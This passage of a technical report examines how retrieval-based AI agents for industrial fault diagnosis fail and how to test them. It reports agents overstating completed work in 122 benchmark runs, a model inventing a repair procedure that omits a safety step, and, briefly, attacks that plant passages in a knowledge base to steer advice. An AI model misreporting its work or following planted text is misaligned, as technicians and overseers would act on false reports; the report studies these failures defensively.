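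The same system did invent a procedure when asked how to remove a radio antenna. The manual's instructions, on page 337, are to switch off the master switch, remove four screws and washers, and pull the antenna away from the fuselage to disconnect its cable. The search returned five other pages, including page 338, which has only a drawing of the antenna. From these, GPT-4.1 wrote a fluent list of steps that began with disconnecting the cable and never mentioned the master switch. A technician who followed it might work on live equipment and cause a short circuit. The answer relied only on figures, which was a sign that the steps were invented. Fetching the pages after a match wouldn't have helped, because the instructions were on the page before the drawing.

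### Outdated and conflicting text

Most of the controlled evidence on how models handle bad documents comes from outside industry. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed. They took questions that a model had answered correctly without documents and asked them again with one outdated document. GPT-5.5 no longer gave the correct answer to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had first answered correctly.

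That 89% may partly reflect an instruction to follow the document. Adding such an instruction raised the rate from 37% to 75% for one smaller model and from 30% to 66% for another. Even rates of 30% and 37% would be serious in a plant. The open models that Ahmed and colleagues tested followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time, so their problem was telling which documents still applied.

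In a separate test of 50 changes, the models received the same older guidance with a question dated either before or after the change. They rarely adjusted their answers to the date until the prompt stated when the guidance stopped applying. With that sentence added, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in 47. A passage's version tag should therefore also state when the passage stopped applying, and to which machines. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could move outdated text up the ranking.

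Telling a model to trust its documents can also cause errors when a document is wrong. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one statement in a document so that it supported a wrong answer to a trivia question. They tested each of 15 systems on questions it had answered correctly without documents. GPT-5.6 adopted the wrong answer about 20% of the time when told to prioritize the documents, and about 8% of the time when allowed to rely on its own knowledge. These errors resemble the harmful acceptances in Kim's study, but here the wrong information came from a document.

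When a model's answer conflicts with the manual, it is better to instruct the model to report the conflict and leave the decision to a person. Letting the model overrule the manual would be unsafe in a plant, where the correct step may exist only in the manual.

The similarly named *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) compared different kinds of bad documents, using 700 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The table shows the share of correct answers for three of the five models tested, with ranges covering three levels of severity.

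| Documents supplied | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3 (32 billion parameters) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 83% | 42% |
| Correct | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Plausible but wrong answer | 73–76% | 29–31% | 25–28% |
| Direct contradiction of the right answer | 88–90% | 36–46% | 23–38% |
| Errors in numbers | 96–97% | 91–94% | 88–89% |
| Supposedly uninformative text | 99% | 99% | 89–97% |

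Wrong documents misled Opus far less than they misled Qwen, although Qwen answered slightly better without any documents. Builders therefore can't use a model's general knowledge to judge how easily wrong documents will mislead it.

The last two rows are less reassuring than they look. Llama scored 42% without documents and at least 89% with the supposedly uninformative ones, so those texts must still have revealed many of the answers. The documents with number errors still identified the correct option, but the answer needed from a maintenance manual is often the number itself.

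*Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (Damarla and Zhu, 2026) provides the closest evidence for industrial questions. Its 534 test questions cover which sensor would reveal a given failure, or the reverse, for machines such as pumps, motors and transformers. A small Qwen model trained on similar questions got 88% right, and a search method without a language model got 73%. When the researchers reworded the questions, shuffled the options and added more tempting wrong ones, the model's score fell to 41–43% and the search method's to 27–29%, about what random guessing would have scored on the original questions.

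This suggests that both methods depended heavily on familiar wording and easy alternatives. Damarla and Zhu tested the search and the model separately, so their results don't show how a model handles conflicting passages. A larger model might also be less fragile.

### Citations that don't support the advice

A citation lets a technician check advice, but it can also make unsupported advice look trustworthy. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from online expert communities to ten language models with web search. They used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare 761,495 citations with the cited pages. It classified 30.6% of the citations as misrepresenting their source, ranging from 12.3% to 44.9% across the ten models. Its classifications agreed well with those of human annotators on samples of 200.

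The models that represented their sources most faithfully tended to choose less suitable ones. GPT-5 misrepresented 42.3% of its sources, but only 8% were unsuitable for the subject. Claude Haiku misrepresented 12.3%, but 30.1% were unsuitable. These rates come from the open web and don't predict the rate for a particular plant. A plant that restricts searches to approved manuals should avoid most unsuitable sources, but a model can still misreport an approved page.

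Checking each claim against its source also misses omissions. In the antenna answer, a checker could confirm from the drawing that screws hold the antenna in place, but it would miss that the answer omits the master switch. To detect the missing step, the checker needs the complete procedure.

### How a wrong diagnosis becomes a precedent

Suppose the case memory contains two confirmed cable faults with a particular signal pattern. The agent wrongly diagnoses the next three faults with that pattern as sensor faults, and the software stores each diagnosis as a case. A search for the five closest cases now returns three labelled as sensor faults and two as cable faults. The agent diagnoses the sixth fault as a sensor fault too, and the software stores that diagnosis as well. The evidence for a sensor fault appears to grow, although nobody has confirmed one.

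*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) points out that the agent's own past mistakes can make up the misleading majority, so this contamination doesn't require an attacker.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with three GPT-4o-mini agents. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified network attacks. The table shows their success rates under different rules for storing new results.

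| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results approved by a language model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, and the third did almost the same. Storing only what a language model approved helped with health records, but the driving agent still did worse than with a fixed memory. The last row represents a careful human reviewer, which Xiong and colleagues simulated using the known answers. In a plant, the nearest equivalent is to store a diagnosis as a case only after someone has confirmed that the repair worked.

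Software can also filter facts before they enter the memory. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) reports that a self-consistency check reduced false entries by 31.8% and 26.6% on two sets of real conversations, but it also rejected some facts that the conversations only implied. The method targets facts that a model makes up while summarizing text. A model that gives the same wrong diagnosis every time could pass the check.

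Deleting a faulty rule from an agent's memory may not permanently remove the error. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) explain that an agent may already have acted on the rule and saved a record of those actions. The agent can then infer the rule again from that record. They found links between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation but don't prove it.

The same study compared memories that held only records of past actions with memories that also held rules, and found that whether the rules did harm depended on the model. Adding them lowered one Llama model's success on all three sets of tasks, which covered household, shopping and science simulations, but raised a Gemma model's success on two of the three.

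Plant staff who find a wrong diagnosis should look for later diagnoses that relied on it and for work orders based on its advice. This requires a log of the cases the agent retrieved for each diagnosis.

### Deliberate tampering

Someone who can edit the knowledge base can change an agent's advice without modifying the agent itself. Yang and colleagues cite research in which planted passages achieved the attacker's aim more than 90% of the time. An attacker could tamper with a manual, a work order or a supplier's document that the software imports automatically.

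The basic defenses are to limit who can add or change documents, require approval, keep earlier versions, and compare stored manuals with the publisher's copies. The agent should treat imported text only as evidence, never as instructions to itself. Another defense is to have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers, which limits the influence of any one planted passage. But if only one passage is correct and the rest concern a different variant of the equipment, this method could discard the correct answer. None of these defenses stops an authorized person from approving a bad document.

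### How well people catch wrong advice

Plants often rely on a technician to catch what the software misses. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested this with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The students had to learn to diagnose its faults by hand and pass a test before they received an automatic aid that named each fault. They were warned to check every diagnosis, and could open the data they needed to do so with a few mouse clicks.

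At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before (20%) followed the diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one earlier failure (5%). Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times beforehand made no clear difference. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the data that contradicted it, and four of those five seem to have looked at the data without taking it in. A log showing that a technician opened the right page is therefore weak evidence that the technician checked the diagnosis.

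Earlier experiments with the same kind of aid had worse results. In one, described in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some of their 24 participants with an aid that sometimes failed to raise an alarm. Those participants later missed fewer faults when the aid stayed silent, but they were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 75% of the participants in the Bahner study followed a wrong diagnosis. Training with missed alarms may therefore do little to prevent unnecessary interventions, and a plant should include both missed alarms and wrong diagnoses in its exercises.

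Aviation experiments also show both kinds of error. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes one in which participants made errors 65% of the time when a computer prompted the wrong action, although the flight instruments contradicted it. When the computer failed to prompt a necessary action, they missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for people without the aid. Manzey and colleagues also describe a study in which pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft did worse with wrong advice than with no aid, especially when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying the problem. But in their own first experiment, over-reliance was similar whether the aid only diagnosed the fault or also planned and carried out the repair.

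These results transfer to plants only in part. Experienced technicians know their machines better than students know a simulator, and may distrust a new tool. But their checks can involve climbing a ladder or stopping a machine, and a language model adds a persuasive explanation that the older aids lacked. Field data would help settle how far the results transfer. Harris and Yellen (2024), in *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, studied how expert truck technicians' repair decisions changed when they received a tool that predicts breakdowns. Researchers could use a similar design for a diagnostic agent and track what technicians do when its advice is wrong.

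### Seven wrong answers, or 27

In two of the Fincantieri question sets, 36% of the answers were wrong. If 100 such answers reach technicians and checking catches 80% of the wrong ones, people will act on about seven:

36 × (1 − 0.80) = 7.2

The 80% is an assumption. It is close to the result for students who had not seen the aid fail, but other experiments give very different figures.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave the right advice in 75% of trials, and participants overrode its wrong advice 35% to 44% of the time, depending on how the interface presented the advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 61% of participants adopted the AI's suggestion when it was wrong. Neither experiment involved industrial work.

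| Basis for the estimate | Wrong advice caught | Wrong answers acted on, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who had seen the aid fail | 95% | 2 |
| Assumption | 80% | 7 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, best interface | 44% | 20 |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 39% | 22 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, worst interface | 35% | 23 |
| Bahner and colleagues | 25% | 27 |

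Most of these mistakes would probably waste time without injuring anyone. But the 36 don't include answers that were only incomplete, which made up another 16 to 20 out of every 100 in those question sets. An incomplete answer can be dangerous if it leaves out a step.

Rejecting advice can also cause harm. The interface that helped people override the most wrong advice also led them to reject 32% of the right advice, compared with 23% for the interface that helped least. At those rates, people would reject about 21 of the other 64 answers with the first interface and 14 with the second. A technician who spots a wrong diagnosis also still needs to find the right one. In the complementarity experiment, people who rejected a wrong suggestion got the answer right only 29% of the time, although these were hard questions on which the AI had low confidence.

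The technician also needs evidence independent of the agent. A technician who checks a torque value only against the page the agent cites will confirm the value even if the page is for the wrong pump.

### What an empty accident record would show

The antenna procedure was a test output, and nobody is known to have followed it. A lack of published accidents or near misses involving a diagnostic agent would be weak evidence of safety. An investigator may record that a technician fitted the wrong seal without asking where the instruction came from. Work orders often omit the cause of a fault, let alone the advice behind a repair, and a company may not disclose a near miss.

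Reviewers can also miss cases when they classify incidents. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes instructions for finding AI incidents in which people relied on a system too much, which exclude incidents in which the AI simply made an error. A reviewer can't reliably classify an incident if the report doesn't say whether anyone checked the advice.

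A plant has to follow up many jobs to show that the agent rarely causes harm. If it follows up n independent jobs in which technicians used the agent and finds no harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate of harm is roughly 3/n. After 100 such jobs, the rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 jobs without harm, all followed up closely enough to detect any. A plant can't calculate this limit from a count of accidents unless it also records how often technicians used the agent.

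### Matching safeguards to failures

Several of these failures are easier to spot when a recommendation separates readings from inferences, as the one for the chilled-water pump does, but each failure still needs its own safeguard.

| Failure | Safeguard | What the safeguard misses |
|---|---|---|
| Similar symptom, different cause | Before replacing a part, do a check that distinguishes the likely causes | A cause nobody listed, or a fault that disappears during the check |
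| Wrong equipment variant | Filter by the equipment register and check the nameplate | A modification that changed neither |
| Superseded procedure | State in each passage which machines it covers and when it stops applying | A safety notice that nobody has loaded yet |
| Past repair that didn't work | Require a recorded result and search for repeat orders | A fault that returns long after the record was closed |
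| No true match | Set a minimum score and let the agent abstain | Noise that scores as high as a real match |
| Correct source misread | Show the original table row or step, with its units, beside the advice | An error in the manual, or a reader who only glances at it |
| Invented step or value | Have software copy whole approved steps | A perfect copy of the wrong procedure |
| Unsupported citation | Check each claim against the exact passage | A warning or step that the answer leaves out |
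| Agent's guess stored as a case | Keep unconfirmed diagnoses out of the case memory | A fault that went away by itself and made a wrong repair look successful |
| Tampering | Restrict editing and compare manuals with the publisher's copies | A bad document that an authorized person approved |
| False reassurance | List the readings behind the advice and set a date for the next check | A fault that develops before that date |

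## Testing an agent before anyone relies on it

Most of the errors described so far are easier to find in old records than on a running machine. The order of the tests matters because a mistake in an early one, such as leaving the answer in the case memory, makes every later score unreliable.

### The decision and the cost of an error

How accurate an agent needs to be depends on what the plant will do with its output. A false alarm that sends a technician to read a gauge wastes ten minutes, while one that stops a paper machine can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Before testing, plant staff should write down the decision the output will inform, the costs of a false alarm and of a missed fault, and the scores the agent must reach. Setting those scores in advance also stops anyone from adjusting them to fit the results.

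When faults are rare, the pass mark is hard to judge by intuition. Suppose an agent checks 10,000 battery records, of which 0.18% are faulty, matching the share of abnormal records in the battery study. It catches 95% of the faulty records (its sensitivity, or recall) and clears 99% of the healthy ones (its specificity).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| Healthy | 100 | 9,882 | 9,982 |
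| Total | 117 | 9,883 | 10,000 |

Only 17 of the 117 alarms are real, or about 15%. If p is the share of records that are faulty, the general formula is

share of alarms that are real = sensitivity · p / (sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p))

The agent's overall accuracy is 99%, but a program that never raised an alarm would score 99.8% and miss every fault. Nearly all the records are healthy, so overall accuracy barely depends on how the agent classifies the 18 faulty ones.

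A balanced test set also hides the problem, because with equal numbers of faulty and healthy records, 99% of the same agent's alarms would be real. A builder who tests on a balanced set should recalculate the percentage of real alarms using the share of faults expected in service.

Whether it is acceptable for 15% of alarms to be real depends on the cost of responding. On average, responding pays off if catching a real fault saves more than about seven times the cost of one response. This is much easier to achieve when the response is reading a gauge than when it is stopping production. For half of the alarms to be real, specificity would have to rise from 99% to about 99.8%.

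### Machines and dates outside the memory

The next step is to separate the test cases from the case memory. MindRAG's keyword vote fell from 82% to 36% when the memory no longer held recordings from the same component, so how the cases are separated can matter more than which model is used.

A plant needs two versions of the test. One imitates normal use by keeping each machine's history up to the moment of the reading and removing everything written later, including revisions to manuals. The other removes all of the machine's records, as if the machine had just arrived. In both versions, all the records from one fault have to stay on the same side of the split.

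The builder also needs a separate set of cases for choosing the number of matches, the minimum similarity score and the wording of the prompt. If the builder tries 20 prompts on the final test cases and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

### Separate scores for the search and the diagnosis

An overall score doesn't show which part of an agent to fix. Three measurements do:

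- **Retrieval alone:** how often the right case or passage is among the top K. Somebody who knows the equipment has to mark the right items in advance, including the test cases for which the store has none.
- **Diagnosis with the correct evidence:** how often the model names the right fault when a person hands it the right case and passage.
- **The whole system:** how often the diagnosis is right when the agent does its own searching.

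Suppose the search finds the right evidence 60% of the time. The model is right in 90% of cases with that evidence and in 20% without it. The whole system should then be right about 62% of the time:

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62

A model that read evidence perfectly would raise the predicted score to only 68%, while a search that succeeded 90% of the time would raise it to 83%. If the measured score is well below the predicted score, wrong matches are probably causing the model to misdiagnose cases it could have solved without the search.

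### Baselines and the ground-vehicle study

The whole system then has to perform better than retrieval alone, the language model alone and the best specialist model available. The comparison with the specialist model matters because, in Kim's chemical plant test, the specialist model did better alone than with a language model added.

Lukens, Bishof and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation Framework for Fault Diagnosis Using Technical Manuals in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, ran this kind of comparison for a US Army truck. The truck's 1998 operator's manual lists 224 fault codes in 22 vehicle systems and gives a troubleshooting procedure for each code. GPT-4.1 wrote 300 observations like those a driver might report, each based on one code and its manual text. An older model, GPT-3.5, then suggested possible faults for each observation, and a second call to GPT-3.5 judged whether any suggestion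 matched the true code.

In the open-ended task, the model answered in its own words. The researchers compared the model alone with three forms of RAG. One searched the manual's raw text in blocks of 1,000 characters, another searched the cleaned text, and the third searched a table with an entry for each fault code.

| Open-ended task | Model alone | RAG, raw text | RAG, cleaned text | RAG, table |
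|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the true code (mean F1) | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Suggestions unlike any code in the manual | 94.4% | 78.6% | 78.3% | 77.3% |
| Observations with a correct suggestion, according to the judge | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

Retrieval brought the wording of the suggestions closer to the manual's, but more than three-quarters of them still didn't resemble any code. Lukens and colleagues call this share the hallucination rate, although many of the suggestions were sensible. When a driver reported a lot of water coming out of the air tanks, the correct code described that symptom, while without retrieval, the model suggested causes such as a worn drain valve. The manual's codes describe what an operator can observe, but the model mostly answered with causes, so the codes were a poor standard for judging its suggestions.

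The researchers therefore set a second task in which the model had to choose from the list of codes. They also added a search that returned the closest codes without using a language model.

| Fixed-label task | Model alone | RAG, raw text | RAG, cleaned text | RAG, table | Search alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True code among the suggestions | 69.6% | 64.3% | 62.3% | 57.3% | 86.3% |
| The same, according to the judge | 86.3% | 88.7% | 89.3% | 84.7% | 97.3% |
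| Right vehicle system among the suggestions | 87.0% | 87.3% | 91.3% | 90.7% | 95.7% |
| Reported accuracy | 96.2% | 93.6% | 93.2% | 93.2% | 96.7% |
| Seconds per 100 observations | 301 | 323 | 334 | 334 | 117 |

Search alone beat the language model alone, which had only the list of codes, by almost 17 points and took less than half the time. All three forms of RAG did worse than the model alone. In about one case in six, search alone and the model alone were both right but most of the RAG versions were wrong, so the retrieved text seems to have led the model away from the right answer. Without the search-only baseline, the team would have concluded that the model alone was the best option.

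The model was still useful on some observations. When a driver reported that the temperature gauge was climbing into the red, the search returned codes containing the word "temperature" and missed "engine overheats", which the model found. The published breakdown implies that at least one of the two, used alone, was right for about 94% of the observations, so a good way of combining them could have done better than either.

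The accuracy row is misleading because, as with rare faults, most of the score comes from easy negatives. Its figures appear to be based on 1,500 separate suggestions, five for each observation, and measure how often the judge correctly marked a suggestion as right or wrong. At most one suggestion in five can be the true code, so a judge that marked every suggestion wrong would have scored between 83% and 89%.

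The study doesn't show that search beats language models in general. GPT-4.1 had the manual's text when it wrote the observations, so their wording probably favored the search. GPT-3.5 is also far behind current models, which would probably choose better from 224 codes. However, GPT-3.5 may have seen this public manual in training, an advantage it wouldn't have with a private one. The study also accepted only one code as correct for each observation, although one symptom can have several valid codes.

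### Missing, wrong and outdated evidence

When an agent beats its baselines, it does so with evidence the builder arranged. The next tests keep the same faults but change one item of evidence at a time.

| Change | Good response |
|---|---|
| Remove the matching case and procedure | Report that there is no precedent and refer the fault to an engineer |
| Substitute a case with the same symptom but a different cause | Name both causes and a check that distinguishes them |
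| Substitute a superseded revision of the manual | Reject it, or warn that it no longer applies |
| Add a passage that contradicts the right one | Report the conflict |
| Freeze or delete a sensor reading | Report that the reading is unusable, without assuming it is normal |

Each altered case should run alongside an unaltered copy, for the same reason that Kim repeated the first prompt.

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a set of industrial maintenance tasks from IBM, includes one that tests whether an agent will decline to answer. The agent is asked to forecast a chiller's energy use for the coming week. The power readings for the previous six days are all zero because the chiller was off, so the correct response is that there isn't enough data for a forecast.

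An agent that can decline to answer needs two scores, one for how many cases it answers and one for how many of those answers are wrong, because it could avoid every error by never answering. Suppose one version of an agent answers 70 of 100 cases and gets seven wrong, while another answers 95 and gets 19 wrong. The second version gives 13 more right answers and 12 more wrong ones. It may be better if a wrong answer wastes an hour and an engineer's review takes two, but probably not if a wrong answer can damage a turbine.

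Repeat runs show whether a good result was a fluke. Patel and colleagues recommend a measure called Pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 90% chance of success on each would succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent tends to fail the same hard tasks repeatedly, so a builder has to measure Pass^k directly. The main AssetOpsBench results use k = 1, so they don't measure consistency.

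### Exam questions about machines

Published benchmarks can help a builder choose a model, but many test general knowledge. *FailureSensorIQ* (2025), the source of the sensor questions that Damarla and Zhu used, has 8,296 multiple-choice questions about ten types of machine. In the original tests, models chose exactly the right set of answers less than 21% of the time on the 5,629 questions with several correct options.

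Damarla and Zhu's small Qwen model scored 55.4% before training. They randomly split the 2,667 questions with one correct option into training and test sets, so questions about the same machine and failure could appear in both. The trained model's score also varied with the number of options, from 99% with two to 82% with five. *Transduction is All You Need for Structured Data Workflows* (2025) explains that the benchmark's alterations to its questions don't change the knowledge needed to answer them. The trained model's drop on altered questions is therefore better evidence of how it would perform in service than its original score.

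Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, tested a language model on an existing professional exam. US reactor operators took this 50-question exam on engineering fundamentals until 2021 and needed 80% to pass, with no rounding up. The researchers gave 14 past papers, with 697 usable questions, to Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters that can run on one workstation. They also trained a version on other exam questions with worked explanations, and tested both versions with and without passages from government handbooks.

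| Setup | Questions right | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.9% | 0 of 14 |
| Original model with retrieval | 62.3–64.6% | 0 of 14 |
| Trained model | 75.6% | 4 of 14 |
| Trained model with retrieval | 77.6–79.8% | 5–8 of 14 |

The ranges cover two ways of splitting the handbooks. Splitting at headings worked better for the original model and splitting into fixed-length blocks worked better for the trained one, so a builder who changes the model should test the search again. Without retrieval, training raised the score on text-only questions from 47% to 78% but lowered the score on questions with a figure from 71% to 65%, a drop that can't be seen in the totals.

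Hwang and colleagues removed 711 questions from the training material because their text matched questions in the test papers. Each exam also included about five reworded versions of older questions, which text matching can't find, so some overlap may remain. The 95% interval for the best score, 76.6% to 82.6%, includes the pass mark. The researchers point out that a person who passed eight of 14 sittings would not be considered reliably qualified. The exam also leaves out emergency procedures and site-specific rules, and a full license also required a site-specific exam and an operating test.

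### From knowledge to diagnosis

*CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for civil aviation maintenance, tests the same models on both knowledge and fault reasoning. Its seven task types include 7,969 multiple-choice questions, 202 open questions and 50 fault trees built from real repairs to Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 aircraft.

One fault tree covers a weather radar that showed storms in clear skies. Mechanics replaced the control panel and transceiver, then found burn marks at the antenna and replaced it too. Nine days later the radar failed again. They moved the transceiver to another aircraft, and the fault moved with it. At each stage, the model receives the history so far and has to suggest the next likely causes.

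| Model | Multiple choice | Open questions | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Instruct (235 billion parameters) | 68.9% | 61.9 | 58 |
| Kimi K2 | 65.7% | 49.0 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.8% | 44.8 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.3% | 47.0 | 48 |

Kimi K2 ranked second on multiple choice and second to last on the fault trees. With only 50 trees, a score of 58% could plausibly reflect a true rate from about 44% to 71%, so small differences in score mean little. Even so, a builder can't rely on a multiple-choice score to predict how well a model will trace a fault. The fault trees are easier than real troubleshooting in one way, because the model doesn't have to decide which measurements to make.

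The tasks in AssetOpsBench are closer to an agent's daily work. All 141 take place in a simulated environment and involve searching sensor data, failure tables and work orders for four chillers and two air-handling units. The best model in the main test, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks, but 38% when it had to plan all its steps in advance. Letting agents ask for clarification raised the completion rate of another model, Llama 4 Maverick, from 59% to 66%.

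The average combines very different results on different jobs. On additional sets of tasks, the agents were nearly perfect on 42 tasks based on an industrial work-order system but completed only 26.7% of 15 tasks about compressor faults. An automatic review of 881 recorded runs found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. This error matters especially in maintenance, where someone may close a work order because the agent reported the job as done.

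Much of the difficulty is in retrieving the data. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) put the same information into a graph database and had GPT-4 write queries instead of reading documents. GPT-4's score on 139 of the tasks rose from 65% to 82–83%. A program with hand-written rules and no language model reached 99%, but Mandarapu and Kunkunuru wrote the rules for this benchmark's types of question and acknowledge that another benchmark would require rewriting them. The program also answered 53 of the 139 tasks from built-in knowledge, without looking anything up.

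| Test | What it measures | Best score found |
|---|---|---|
| FailureSensorIQ | Knowledge of which sensors reveal which failures | 88.0% with one correct option, about 40% after rewording |
| Reactor operator exam | Knowledge of engineering fundamentals | 79.8%, with 8 of 14 papers passed |
| CAMB | Aviation knowledge, and reasoning from repair histories | 68.9% on multiple choice, 58 on fault trees |
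| AssetOpsBench | Finding and using stored plant data | 82–83% with a language model, 99% with rules written for the test |

Most of these scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the strongest current models would probably do better. But none of the four tests has an agent diagnose a developing fault from live data and then checks the diagnosis against what the repair found. DiagnosticIQ, which matches alerts to actions, doesn't do this either, so a plant has to run that test on its own machines.

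### Model judges, expert scores and field trials

Using a language model to grade answers is fast and cheap but can give misleading results. In the ground-vehicle study's fixed-label task, the language model judge overestimated the share of observations with a correct suggestion by 11 to 27 points. It also ranked two of the RAG versions above the model alone, when both did worse. In the Fincantieri experiment, judges agreed only loosely with the researchers' own scores. The choice of judge also matters. When Patel and colleagues compared candidate judges with human experts, GPT-4.1 was right only 69% of the time, so they chose a different model.

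Grading is even weaker when there is no correct answer to compare against. In *FactoryLLM*, Pulse, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 30 questions about a factory robot and its control software. They had no reference answers and used language models to score the results. All three models scored above 0.88 for groundedness, meaning their answers stuck closely to the retrieved text. Graders can use this score to detect invented steps, but not to detect a procedure taken from the wrong manual.

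Experts can judge whether advice is safe, complete and practical, even when there is no single right answer. But Lukens and colleagues concluded after their earlier study of GE Vernova cases that expert checking took too much time and money to use throughout development. *PHM-Bench* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) proposes automatic scoring where possible and expert review for the rest, which is a reasonable compromise.

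One expert's score isn't very reliable either. In AssetOpsBench, a panel rated how realistic 25 of the tasks were. Individual ratings had a reliability of 0.23 (1 means perfect consistency), compared with 0.88 for the panel's average. A plant should therefore use several experts. It should also hide which system wrote each piece of advice and include some advice that is known to be wrong. If the experts approve the bad advice, their approval of the rest means little. Even a good panel can judge only whether advice fits the evidence on paper. Technicians find out what was actually wrong with the machine when they repair it.

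A field trial can supply that. It can start with the agent's advice hidden from the technicians, which puts no one at risk and lets the plant compare each diagnosis with what the repair found. Later, the plant can randomly assign jobs to be done with or without the agent and compare the time to a successful repair, the number of healthy parts replaced and the number of repeat work orders. Assigning whole crews may be better, because technicians who see the advice on one job will remember it on the next. Lukens and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which an AI assistant helped less experienced technicians. A trial of a few months will probably include few of the rarest and most dangerous faults, so the plant still needs the tests with altered evidence.

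### Counting faults instead of records

A test with thousands of records may contain only a handful of faults. If N records come from faults with m records each, and ρ is the correlation between results for records of the same fault, the records carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. Suppose ten faults produce 1,000 records each and ρ is 0.9. The 10,000 records are then worth about 11 independent ones. The battery study's 10,024 abnormal records came from nine vehicles, and the number of separate faults behind them may be quite small.

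The 3/n limit on the rate of harm applies to missed faults too. In exact terms, to support a claim, with 95% confidence, that it detects more than a share s of all faults of some kind, an agent must catch every one of at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(s)

independent faults. That means 29 faults for a claim of 90% detection, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. A single miss raises the 59 to 93. These counts apply to each kind of fault separately, because success with 59 worn bearings says little about cracked shafts.

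A plant with six confirmed outer-ring faults a year would need almost ten years to collect 59. It can pool faults from similar machines at other sites or deliberately damage bearings on a test rig, though rig faults tend to be cleaner than real ones. Software can also generate test cases. *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026) describes a program that does this for AssetOpsBench and applies it to power transformers. Generated cases are useful for checking whether an agent calls its tools correctly, but they can't replace an equal number of real faults, because cases built from one model of a fault all share that model's mistakes.

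### Minimum evidence for each use

How much evidence a plant needs depends on how thoroughly the agent's output is checked before it affects the machine. The counts here are starting points, and a plant where an error could injure someone should require more.

| Use | Evidence needed first | Independent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Search assistance, where the technician reads the source | Better results than the existing search on technicians' own queries; correct handling of equipment variants and superseded revisions | 100 queries, which give a margin of about 10 points either way |
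| Diagnostic advice, where the technician decides | Better results than search alone, the model alone and the best specialist, on later dates and unseen machines; good responses to altered evidence; a trial with hidden advice and confirmed repairs | 59 confirmed faults of each kind without a miss, to claim 95% detection, plus enough healthy running time to measure false alarms |
| Automatic action, where nobody checks first | All the evidence for diagnostic advice; tests of each action under wrong diagnoses and failed sensors; a tested handover and shutdown; separate protection that the agent can't override | 299 realistic trials of each action without harm, to claim that it is safe 99% of the time |

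## Running an agent in a plant: people, records and rules

In August 2026, the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for US nuclear plants. Staff ask questions in plain language, and NIVA searches industry documents and writes answers with citations. It does the retrieval part of a diagnostic agent's work, but an assistant for troubleshooting equipment was still in development at the launch.

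### What NIVA searches, and who can use it

Atomic Canyon's partners were a trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, and two other industry bodies, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and INPO, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Austin (2026), in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, lists INPO as the sponsor and EPRI as the project manager. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that the three industry bodies chose Atomic Canyon through a competitive process.

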